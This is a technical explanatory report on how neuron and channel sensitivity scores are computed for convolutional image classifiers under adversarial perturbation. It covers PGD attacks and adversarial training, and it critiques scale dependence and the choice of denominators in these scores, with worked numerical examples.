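# Neuron and channel sensitivity scores under adversarial perturbation in image classifiers

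## The units, the attacks and the two kinds of network

A neuron or channel sensitivity score measures how much the output of one internal part of an image classifier changes when an adversarial image replaces a natural one. An adversarial image is a copy of the natural image with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the classifier err. Researchers compute these scores mostly on convolutional neural networks, a long-established design for image recognition. They usually do so to compare networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained to withstand adversarial images.

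### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another by sliding a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the input (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). At each location, the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products to get one entry of an output grid. If the input has several grids, the kernel has one slice for each, and the layer adds the slices' results together. Each kernel produces one output grid.

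The textbook section *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives a small example whose input is two 3×3 grids, holding the numbers 0 to 8 and 1 to 9. The kernel has two 2×2 slices, which read row by row are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4. In the top left corner, the first slice gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and the second gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, so the first output entry is 56. The other three entries are 72, 104 and 120. A second kernel adds 1 to each of the original weights and outputs 76, 100, 148 and 172. A third adds 2 and outputs 96, 128, 192 and 224.

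Each of those three output grids is a channel. Papers use different terms for this, and the most confusing is "neuron". *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a neuron's output as one channel of the feature map, which is a whole grid rather than a single number. Below, "channel" always means the whole grid, "position" means one entry in it, and "unit" means anything that receives a score, including a neuron in a fully connected layer.

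How many positions a channel has depends on the layer. For an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, a border of $p$ zeros and a step of $s$ between locations, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32×32 pixels, and a 3×3 kernel with padding $p = 1$ and stride $s = 1$ preserves that size, so each channel has 1,024 positions. With $s = 2$, the width drops to 16 and each channel has 256 positions. A score that summed changes over positions would therefore favour the early, larger layers.

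According to the textbook section, training optimises channels to be useful jointly, so an edge may correspond to a direction in the space of all channels, which is a weighted mixture of several. A single channel therefore shouldn't be assumed to detect one thing, such as an edge or a wheel, and a score for a single channel cannot pick up a mixture.

Two further operations usually follow the convolution. The first is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It rescales each channel with a mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, one pair per channel:

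$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + c}} + \beta,$$

where $c$ is a small constant for numerical stability. During training $\mu$ and $v$ come from the current batch of images, so the value for one image depends on which others share its batch. At test time they are fixed, and the whole operation is a linear transform. This has a consequence for anyone comparing two images. If $x$ and $x'$ are the values at one position for the natural and the adversarial image, then $y - y' = \gamma (x - x')/\sqrt{v + c}$. The shift cancels and the scale stays, so two channels with the same change in their inputs can show quite different changes in their outputs because training gave them different scales.

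The second operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$. If the value at a position goes from −3 to −1, the change is 2 when measured before the ReLU and 0 when measured after it. If the value goes from −3 to 2, the change is 5 before and 2 after. A description of the change in a channel is therefore incomplete unless it includes the point in the sequence where the change was measured.

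Between layers, pooling shrinks the grids by replacing small patches with their maximum or average. Global average pooling takes this to the limit and reduces each channel to a single number, its mean over all positions. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a substitute for fully connected layers, with one channel per class and the averages going straight into the final probabilities. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a version with a linear layer in between. Write $F_k$ for the pooled value of channel $k$ and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects it to class $c$. The class score, or logit, is

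$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

apart from a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. (They also define $F_k$ as a sum over positions, not a mean, which only changes the scale of the weights.) The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The class with the largest logit wins. The layer that supplies the $F_k$ is the penultimate layer, and it is the one place where a channel's effect on the outcome is easy to read off, since $w_k^c$ is exactly how much the logit of class $c$ rises when $F_k$ rises by one.

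The three channels from the worked example average 88, 124 and 160. Suppose they feed two classes, A with weights 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, and B with weights −0.01, 0.02 and 0. The logits are 1.40 for A and 1.60 for B, so the label is B, with a probability of about 55%. If the first channel's average rises from 88 to 98 and the others stay the same, A's logit rises to 1.60, B's falls to 1.50, and the label changes to A.

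### Adversarial examples and the search for them

*Network In Network* and its successors classify ordinary photographs well, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately chosen, imperceptible change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. It coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Research on the problem continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens by describing pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye but receive different labels.

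A perturbation usually counts as small if its norm is no greater than a limit ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of ε = 8 lets every red, green and blue value move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so it limits the total change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) uses typical budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.0 in ℓ2 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs.

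These two budgets permit rather different images. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget would allow a single value to change by half the full range. The size of ε also depends on the pixel scale. Zhang and colleagues report an ℓ2 attack with ε = 80, which presumably refers to the 0–255 scale and equals about 0.31 on the 0–1 scale.

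*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single unit to explain why such small changes matter. A unit that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ changes by $w^\top \eta$ when the input changes by $\eta$. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the sum increases most when every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the increase is $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows with $n$ even though the budget per pixel stays the same. For 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by nearly 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

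This account fits a convolutional layer less well than a unit connected to the whole image. A 3×3 kernel on a colour image covers 27 values, so $n$ is small in the first layer, and a large effect has to build up over many layers. This is one reason to measure the change at each layer instead of only at the network's input and output.

For a deep network nobody can write down the worst perturbation, so an attack searches for a bad one. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

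$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping every value to within ε of the original. PGD-20 is this procedure with 20 steps. One of Zhang and colleagues' settings has ε = 8 and ten steps of $8/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$, so a pixel value that keeps moving the same way hits the limit at the fourth step and stays there. The method has lasted: *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) still illustrates adversarial attacks with ℓ∞-bounded PGD.

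Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD does nearly as well as any gradient-based attack can, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The runs ended far apart, and the angles between their perturbations were close to 90 degrees. An image therefore has many very different adversarial versions that are about equally damaging, and a score computed from a single run describes the response to only one of them.

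### Adversarial training

Standard training picks weights that make the average loss on natural images small. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the objective. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem, here for an ℓ∞ budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice the two alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of images, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to classify that batch correctly, and PGD then computes new perturbations for the next batch using the updated weights.

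Recipes differ in ways that a comparison of scores ought to mention. Mądry and colleagues replace the natural images with perturbed ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues mix the two in equal parts. The latter tested a standard and an adversarially trained VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers with a linear layer on top, on CIFAR-10 under PGD with growing ℓ∞ budgets:

| Network | Natural images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
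|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 20.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.1% | 72.2% | 57.5% | 44.9% | 37.2% |

The figures under attack are robust accuracies, the share of test images still classified correctly. Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on natural images by six points and raised its robust accuracy at ε = 8 by 37 points. The loss on natural images was larger in Suri and Evans's ImageNet tests, where the standard network had 76.1% accuracy and the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 62.4%. This literature calls such networks robust relative to standard ones, but PGD still succeeded against this one 62.3% of the time, at half the CIFAR-10 budget.

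### The question, and a name with two meanings

Both rows of the table come from the same architecture and test images. Between the pixels and the logits, the standard network turns a small change into a large one, while the adversarially trained network often does not. The scores are an attempt to find where this happens. They measure only how much each internal unit's activation changes between a natural image and its adversarial counterpart.

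The network applies the same weights to the clean and the adversarial image, so a change in pixels can change the label only by changing channel activations along the way. At the penultimate layer, the change in the logit for class $c$ is exactly $\sum_k w_k^c \, \Delta F_k$, the sum of each channel's change in activation times its weight. Zhang and colleagues similarly reason that a robust network should have similar hidden representations for the two images, and that one can study robustness by measuring how far apart those representations are. There is also some reason to expect the differences to follow a pattern. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes another neuron-level measure of robustness, compared activations for 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and found that images with the same classification produced very similar outputs on the same neuron.

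If the scores locate the change, they might show what adversarial training alters inside a network. But they might not, because a channel whose activation changes under attack does not necessarily contribute to the error. For example, if a channel in the penultimate layer has equal weights for the right class and the wrong one, its activation can change by any amount without affecting the difference between their logits.

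The term "neuron sensitivity" refers to two nearly opposite quantities. Zhang and colleagues use it for the average distance a channel moves between natural and adversarial images, so a high value marks a sensitive channel. Suri and Evans use it for the smallest change to a neuron's output that flips the label, so a high value marks an insensitive neuron. In the example with classes A and B, changing the first channel's average by about 6.7 is enough to flip the label, and that figure is the same whether an actual attack moves the channel by 10 or by 0.1. *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (2026) also follows this second usage, defining a pixel's sensitivity as the amount it must change before a given neuron's activation changes. The rest of this report uses Zhang and colleagues' definition.

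## How to compute neuron sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues score a channel by how far its map moves, on average, between a natural image and its adversarial version. Write $F_l^m(x)$ for the map that channel $m$ of layer $l$ outputs for image $x$, and $x_i'$ for the adversarial version of image $x_i$. Over $N$ such pairs, the neuron sensitivity is

$$\sigma_l^m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\dim F_l^m(x_i)} \left\| F_l^m(x_i) - F_l^m(x_i') \right\|_1 .$$

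The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute differences over all positions in the map, and $\dim$ is the number of positions, so σ is the mean absolute change per position. Suppose a 2×2 map holds −4, −3, 1 and −2 for the natural image and −3, −3, 2 and −2 for the adversarial one. Two of the four positions change by 1, so the pair contributes 2/4 = 0.5.

An early preprint of the paper left out the division by map size, but the version Zhang and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2021 includes it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) uses the published version as one of its 23 robustness metrics. The division doesn't affect the ranking within a layer, where all the maps are the same size, but it keeps layers with larger maps from scoring higher because of their size. Without it, the same change per position in a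 VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 gives a score 256 times larger in the first convolutional layer than in the last, where a channel has only 4 positions.

*Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) defines nearly the same score under the name "vulnerability". The vulnerability of an internal feature is the expected ℓ1 (Manhattan) distance between its natural and adversarial values. The formula doesn't divide by map size.

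Because σ takes absolute values before averaging, changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If an attack moves an activation of 8 to a neighbouring position that was 0, σ includes two changes of 8, although the channel's average is unchanged. At a penultimate layer with global average pooling, such a shift doesn't change any logit.

### The procedure

Computing neuron sensitivity requires a trained network, labeled natural images, and an adversarial attack. The following steps are for one layer $l$ with $C$ channels.

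```
put the network in evaluation mode
total[m] = 0 for every channel m
for each natural image x with label y:
    x' = attack(network, x, y)
    A  = output of layer l for x       # C maps
    A' = output of layer l for x'
    for each channel m:
        total[m] += mean over positions of |A[m] - A'[m]|
sigma[m] = total[m] / N
sensitive = the k channels with the largest sigma
```

Evaluation mode keeps the batch normalisation statistics fixed. Otherwise σ would include a difference that comes from the other images in the batch.

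The "output of layer $l$" can mean the value straight after the convolution, after batch normalisation or after the ReLU. Madaan and colleagues define a feature as the value after the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues report values for convolutional and ReLU layers separately.

The last line of the pseudocode produces what Zhang and colleagues call the sensitive neurons. They rank channels only within each layer and vary $k$ with the purpose. For a comparison at the last pooling layer of VGG-16, they take the top 20 of its 512 channels, about 4%. Elsewhere they take the top 10% of each layer, which in VGG-16 means roughly 6 channels in the narrowest layers and 51 in the widest. The selected channels also depend on the image pairs. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, they build a separate set for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using 9,000 pairs per class. In one experiment they reselect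 the channels after every epoch of training, using only 200 random images.

The evidence for the 10% cut is that the gap in σ between a standard and an adversarially trained network is distinctly larger for the top tenth of channels than for the rest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if adversarial training divided every channel's σ by five, the channels with the highest scores would still show the largest absolute drop. Top-$k$ selection also returns $k$ channels whatever the scores are. A network whose channels barely change under attack therefore has as many "sensitive neurons" as one whose channels change a lot, so the label only means "more sensitive than the rest of the layer".

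### Why raw scores do not compare

Even within a layer, the ranking depends on something that has no bearing on what the classifier does. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Take one channel in a ReLU network without batch normalisation, multiply its kernel and its bias by $c$, and divide by $c$ all the weights through which the next layer reads it. Write $z$ for the channel's map before the ReLU and $w$ for one of those outgoing weights. What the next layer receives through that weight is

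$$\frac{w}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c z) = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

exactly as before. Maximum and average pooling between the two layers change nothing, since both scale by $c$ as well. Every logit for every possible image is the same, and so are the gradients that PGD follows, which means that the same attack from the same starting point finds the same adversarial image. The channel's map, however, is now $c$ times as large for both images, and σ is $c$ times as large. With $c = 10$, the 2×2 channel above goes from σ = 0.5 to σ = 5.

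Rescaling each channel by its own $c$ can put a layer's channels with nonzero σ in any order, so the top 10% can become the bottom 10% without changing the network's outputs. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of networks connected by such rescalings a "scale orbit". Raw σ varies within an orbit, so it depends on the particular weights as well as the function they compute.

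The rescaling also works in most convolutional networks. In a network with batch normalisation, the factor is applied to the learned scale γ and shift β, because the normalisation would cancel a factor applied to the preceding kernel. Residual networks such as ResNet-18 have skip connections, which carry a channel past a layer and add it back in later. A channel inside a block can still have its own factor, but rescaling a channel on the skip path requires adjusting every layer that writes to it or reads from it.

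Engineers apply this transformation to trained networks. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) wanted to store weights as 8-bit integers, which works badly when one channel's weights span a far wider range than another's. They found strong differences of this kind in a trained MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network, and cite a report that rounding it to 8 bits cut its ImageNet accuracy from 70.9% to 0.1%. They rescale each channel so that the ranges match, which leaves the unrounded network's output unchanged. Computing σ before and after this step would give two different lists of sensitive channels for the same classifier.

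Comparing σ directly between two separately trained networks assumes that their activations have similar scales. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a balance between a channel's incoming and outgoing weights, so two networks with the same architecture and training recipe may well end up on similar scales. The simplest way to check is to report the mean absolute activation on natural images next to σ. If an adversarially trained network has a fifth of the standard network's σ and also a fifth of its activation, the lower σ is not evidence of greater stability.

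Scaling also affects methods that use σ as a training penalty. Madaan and colleagues add the average vulnerability of the hidden layers to the training loss, and Zhang and colleagues add the summed change of the sensitive channels. Training can reduce either penalty without improving robustness by shrinking the activations and enlarging the weights that multiply them, although weight decay discourages this. A drop in σ after such training is therefore weak evidence of robustness on its own, and both teams also measured robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use one coefficient for all the chosen layers, which they acknowledge as a shortcoming because layers contribute differently to robustness. Differences in scale between layers are another reason to distrust a single coefficient.

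### The sensitivity ratio

For their comparisons across layers and perturbation budgets, Zhang and colleagues use a relative version of the score, the sensitivity ratio. It divides the change in the map by the size of the map on the natural image and then averages over images:

$$r_l^m = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\left\| F_l^m(x_i) - F_l^m(x_i') \right\|_1}{\left\| F_l^m(x_i) \right\|_1} .$$

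For the 2×2 example, the change is 2 and the natural map has size 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10, so the ratio is 0.2. If the channel's scale rises by a factor of 10, the change is 20 and the size is 100, so the ratio stays 0.2. In general, the scale factor $c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, as does the number of positions. Guo and colleagues list a measure of the same form for pixels, the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the image, which is a natural starting value for following the ratio through the layers.

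The score's weakness is its denominator, which can be close to zero. Suppose that on 99 images a channel's natural map has size 10 and the attack changes it by 1. On the hundredth, the natural map has size 0.001 and the attack also changes it by 1. The first 99 ratios are 0.1 and the last is 1,000, so the average is about 10.1. One image makes the score about a hundred times larger, though the attack changed the channel by the same amount on every image. Near-zero maps are likely to be common after a ReLU in the upper layers, where a channel may respond to a few kinds of object and output almost nothing for the rest.

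If the natural map is zero everywhere, the ratio is undefined. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, but the constant doesn't grow with $c$, so the score depends on scale again in the channels where the constant has any effect. Excluding images where the natural map is zero can also miss important channels, since the attack may exploit a channel that is inactive on the natural image and active on the adversarial one.

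The ratio also depends on a channel's baseline. If a channel's output never falls below 8, one can subtract 8 from its bias and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. The network then computes the same function, except at positions on a zero-padded border. Nagel and colleagues do this routinely to keep activations small. An attack that used to raise the output from 10 to 11 now raises it from 2 to 3, so the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the change is still 1.

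### Do ReLU layers amplify the error?

Zhang and colleagues found that in their VGG-16, the ratio rises at every ReLU layer relative to the convolutional layer before it, while convolutional layers show the opposite pattern. They conclude that ReLU layers "lead to the error amplification effect" and that convolutions counteract it.

A ReLU cannot increase an absolute difference. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

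$$\left| \max(a, 0) - \max(b, 0) \right| \le |a - b| .$$

At every position, the ReLU removes only the part of the difference that lies below zero, so σ measured right after a ReLU is never larger than σ measured right before it. If the ratio rises across that step, the denominator must have shrunk by a larger factor than the numerator.

In the 2×2 example, the ReLU turns the natural map −4, −3, 1, −2 into 0, 0, 1, 0 and the adversarial map into 0, 0, 2, 0. The change between the maps falls from 2 to 1, which halves σ from 0.5 to 0.25. The size of the natural map falls from 10 to 1, so the ratio of change to size rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

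A rough calculation suggests that the ratio of total change to map size would ordinarily rise at every ReLU in a network whose channels are mostly off. Suppose the values before the ReLU follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the perturbation adds small changes unrelated to those values. About 16% of positions are positive, so the ReLU lets through about 16% of the total change. It keeps only about 7% of the map's size, because most of that size came from negative values. The ratio therefore rises by a factor of about 2.2, even though nothing about the perturbation is adversarial. With a mean of zero the ratio does not change, and with a mean of +1 it falls by about a tenth.

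The ratio has some merit here because the next layer receives only what passes the ReLU, and the perturbation is a larger share of that input. But the denominator before the ReLU was large because of negative values that never reach any later layer. The denominator after the ReLU excludes those values, so the two ratios compare the change with different totals.

If batch normalisation sits between the convolution and the ReLU, its scaling can enlarge differences, so the absolute difference may be larger at the ReLU's output than at the convolution's output. The shift β also changes the denominator. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their VGG-16 has batch normalisation. If it does, a rise in the ratio between the two recording points could reflect real growth in the difference, caused by the normalisation rather than the ReLU.

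The network as a whole could still amplify perturbations. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which Zhang and colleagues cite, describes small perturbations that a deep network progressively amplifies until the prediction is wrong. If absolute differences grow with depth, the growth has to come from the convolutions or the normalisation. Growth must also be measured against a reference scale, because rescaling a whole layer by $c$ can make its absolute differences arbitrarily large.

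### Other denominators

Two changes to the score would avoid most of these problems. Both are suggestions and not established practice for these scores.

The simpler one is to add up the numerators and the denominators over all images before dividing:

$$R_l^m = \frac{\sum_i \left\| F_l^m(x_i) - F_l^m(x_i') \right\|_1}{\sum_i \left\| F_l^m(x_i) \right\|_1} .$$

$R$ equals σ divided by the channel's mean absolute activation on natural images. The factor $c$ still cancels, and a single image that barely activates the channel no longer dominates the result. In the example with 100 images, $R$ is 100/990, or about 0.101, whereas the average of the ratios was 10.1.

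The other is to divide σ by $s$, the standard deviation of the channel's values over all positions of all the natural images. The result is the change under attack in units of the channel's normal variation. It does not depend on $c$. It also does not depend on a constant that the next layer absorbs, because adding a constant to every value changes neither the differences nor the standard deviation. Guo and colleagues already compute the variance within each map and average it over images, but they report it as a separate metric, "neuron uncertainty".

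In networks with batch normalisation, finding $s$ takes almost no extra computation if one records values between the normalisation and the ReLU. Nagel and colleagues note that these values have mean β and standard deviation γ. A learned γ can be negative, so one should take its absolute value. Dividing σ by |γ| at that point removes the learned scale and gives the change in the convolution's output relative to its usual spread. After the ReLU, one has to measure $s$ from the activations, or calculate it from β and γ by assuming the values are normally distributed before the ReLU.

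The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. In the calculation with mean −1, the ratio more than doubles across the ReLU, while σ/s falls by about 40%.

| Score | Channel rescaled by $c$ | Constant absorbed by the next layer | One nearly silent natural image |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | × $c$ | Unchanged | Little effect |
| Sensitivity ratio | Unchanged | Changes | Can dominate |
| Pooled ratio $R$ | Unchanged | Changes | Little effect |
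| σ / $s$ | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little effect |

$R$ and σ/s are still unreliable for a channel that is silent on nearly all natural images, because it has almost no normal activity to compare with. It's better to list such channels separately, with their raw σ, than to let them fill the top of a ranking.

Another option, which takes more computation, uses the other meaning of "neuron sensitivity", defined by Suri and Evans as the smallest change to a neuron's output that flips the label. This minimum also grows by a factor of $c$ under rescaling, so dividing a channel's movement under attack by the minimum for the same image would cancel $c$. The ratio would also relate the movement to the decision. It would be zero for a penultimate channel with equal weights for all classes, since no change in such a channel can flip the label. Computing the ratio requires a search for the minimum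 for every channel and every image, and below the penultimate layer the minimum depends on how one spreads the change over the channel's map.

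## How to compute channel activation magnitude and activation frequency

Neuron sensitivity, σ, measures the change at every position in a map, but the final linear layer of a network such as ResNet-18 receives only each channel's average. Two other scores use that average. Channel activation magnitude is its mean over a set of images, computed separately for natural and adversarial images. Activation frequency is the number of images on which the channel's average exceeds a small threshold. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, computed both scores at the penultimate layer, which has 512 channels in their ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, adapted both scores. Both teams were designing defences that scale channels according to their importance to the prediction, and they used the scores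 to see which channels an attack disturbs.

### Definitions and procedure

Write $A_{k,p}(x)$ for the value at position $p$ of channel $k$ when the input is image $x$, and $P$ for the number of positions. Global average pooling gives

$$F_k(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} A_{k,p}(x).$$

For $N$ natural images $x_i$ and their adversarial versions $x_i'$, the channel's two magnitudes are

$$M_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_k(x_i), \qquad M_k' = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_k(x_i').$$

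The magnitude gap is $M_k' - M_k$, and it is positive if the attack raises the channel's activation on average. In ResNet-18 the penultimate layer ends with a ReLU, so neither magnitude can be negative.

For the frequency, Bai and colleagues take the images of one class and call a channel active if its value exceeds a threshold, for example 1% of the largest value among all 512 channels. If one finds that largest value separately for each image, the count for natural images is

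$$n_k = \#\left\{ i : F_k(x_i) > 0.01 \max_j F_j(x_i) \right\},$$

and $n_k'$ is the same count for the adversarial images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the counts run from 0 to 1,000. Yan and colleagues report frequency as a share of images instead.

One pass over the images gives all of these numbers:

```
put the network in evaluation mode
set M, M', D, n and n' to 0 for every channel
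for each natural image x of the chosen class, with label y:
    x' = attack(network, x, y)
    F  = pooled penultimate-layer values for x     # one number per channel
    F' = pooled penultimate-layer values for x'
    for each channel k:
        M[k]  += F[k] / N
        M'[k] += F'[k] / N
        D[k]  += |F'[k] - F[k]| / N
        n[k]  += 1 if F[k]  > 0.01 * max(F)
        n'[k] += 1 if F'[k] > 0.01 * max(F')
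```

Neither paper reports $D$, the mean absolute change in the pooled value, but it takes almost no extra computation and shows how much of the change the magnitude gap misses.

At the penultimate layer, a channel's gap multiplied by its weight for a class is its contribution to the average change in that class's logit. Unlike the gap and σ, this product does not depend on the channel's scale.

### Why the magnitude gap cannot exceed σ

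For any channel, the three measures of change have a fixed order:

$$\left| M_k' - M_k \right| \;\le\; D_k \;\le\; \sigma_k .$$

Both steps use the fact that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. For the first,

$$\left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left[ F_k(x_i') - F_k(x_i) \right] \right| \le \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \left| F_k(x_i') - F_k(x_i) \right| = D_k .$$

For the second, take a single image pair and write out the pooling:

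$$\left| F_k(x_i') - F_k(x_i) \right| = \left| \frac{1}{P} \sum_p \left[ A_{k,p}(x_i') - A_{k,p}(x_i) \right] \right| \le \frac{1}{P} \sum_p \left| A_{k,p}(x_i') - A_{k,p}(x_i) \right| .$$

The right-hand side is this pair's contribution to $\sigma_k$, so averaging over the pairs gives $D_k \le \sigma_k$. The proof requires mean pooling, unnormalised values, and the same image pairs and recording point for all three quantities.

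Unlike σ, $D$ ignores movement within the map, such as an activation that shifts from one position to another. The two scores are equal when the activations at every position in a map change in the same direction, or when the map has only one position. They are therefore equal at the output of the last pooling layer in the VGG-16 that Zhang and colleagues scored on CIFAR-10, because that layer reduces each 2×2 map to a single number.

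Changes of opposite sign across images cancel in the gap but not in $D$. If the attack raises a channel by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, $D$ is 3 and the gap is 0. The channel may still have helped flip the label on every image.

A small σ thus guarantees a small magnitude gap, but σ can be large even when the gap is small. Neither a small σ nor a small gap guarantees a small change in frequency, and an unchanged frequency doesn't guarantee that either is small. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and an attack raises a channel's pooled value from 0.0199 to 0.0201 on all 1,000 images. The frequency goes from 0 to 1,000 although the pooled value changed by only 0.0002. Another channel's pooled value could rise from 1 to 50 on every image without changing its frequency.

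### Three channels

Take one image pair and a layer with three channels, each a 2×2 map, written here row by row.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural map | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.04, 0, 0, 0 |
| Adversarial map | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.04, 0, 0, 0 |
| σ | **2** | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pooled value | 1 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Magnitude gap | 0 | **1** | 0.25 |
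| Sensitivity ratio | 2 | 0.5 | **25** |
| Active at 1% | yes → yes | yes → yes | no → yes |

In channel A, two positions change by 4, so σ is 8/4 = 2. The pooled value stays at 1, so the gap is 0. Channel B changes by 1 everywhere, so nothing cancels and σ equals the gap. In channel C, only one position changes, by 1, and σ and the gap are both 0.25. The sensitivity ratios are 8/4 for A, 4/8 for B and 1/0.04 for C.

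σ ranks A first, the magnitude gap ranks B first, and the sensitivity ratio ranks C first. Someone who kept only the top channel for further study would study a different one under each score.

For activation frequency, the largest pooled value is 2 on the natural image and 3 on the adversarial one, so the 1% thresholds are 0.02 and 0.03. Channels A and B are above the threshold on both images. Only C changes from inactive to active, rising from 0.01 to 0.26. This result depends on the chosen percentage. At 0.4%, C would be active on both images, and at 10%, on neither.

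With a single pair, the gap's absolute value always equals $D$. Adding a second image, on which the attack lowers every position of channel B from 3 to 2, reduces B's gap to 0 but leaves its σ and $D$ at 1.

### Maximum or mean

*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) also reports an average activation magnitude. It takes the maximum of each map, whereas Bai and colleagues take the mean, and then averages these maxima over the images of one class. In the example, the maximum stays at 4 for A, rises from 2 to 3 for B and rises from 0.04 to 1.04 for C, so B and C now tie with a gap of 1 each.

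The inequality fails for this version, since channel C's gap in maxima is 1 and its σ is 0.25. The gap can be as large as $P$ times σ when the whole change is at the position of the maximum. The maximum can also stay the same when the mean changes. If a map goes from 4, 0, 0, 0 to 4, 4, 4, 4, its maximum is still 4, but its mean rises from 1 to 4. The linear layer in ResNet-18 receives the means, so a gap in maxima does not determine the change in the logits.

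*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), which studies changes in channel activation to correct predictions at test time, uses the average change over images instead of the peak change used in earlier work, because a few particular images may cause the peak. If a channel changes by 100 on one image in a hundred and not at all on the rest, its peak change is 100 and its average change is 1.

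### Dividing by the largest channel

Yan and colleagues divide the mean activations by their absolute maximum, so that the largest channel has the value 1. They do not specify whether the natural and adversarial means share the same divisor, which is an important detail.

With separate divisors, the natural means in the example, 1, 2 and 0.01, become 0.5, 1 and 0.005. The adversarial means, 1, 3 and 0.26, become about 0.33, 1 and 0.087. Channel B, which had the largest gap, now has none. Channel A, whose mean did not change, appears to fall by about 0.17 and now has the largest gap. If an attack doubled every channel's mean, the natural and adversarial values would be identical after division.

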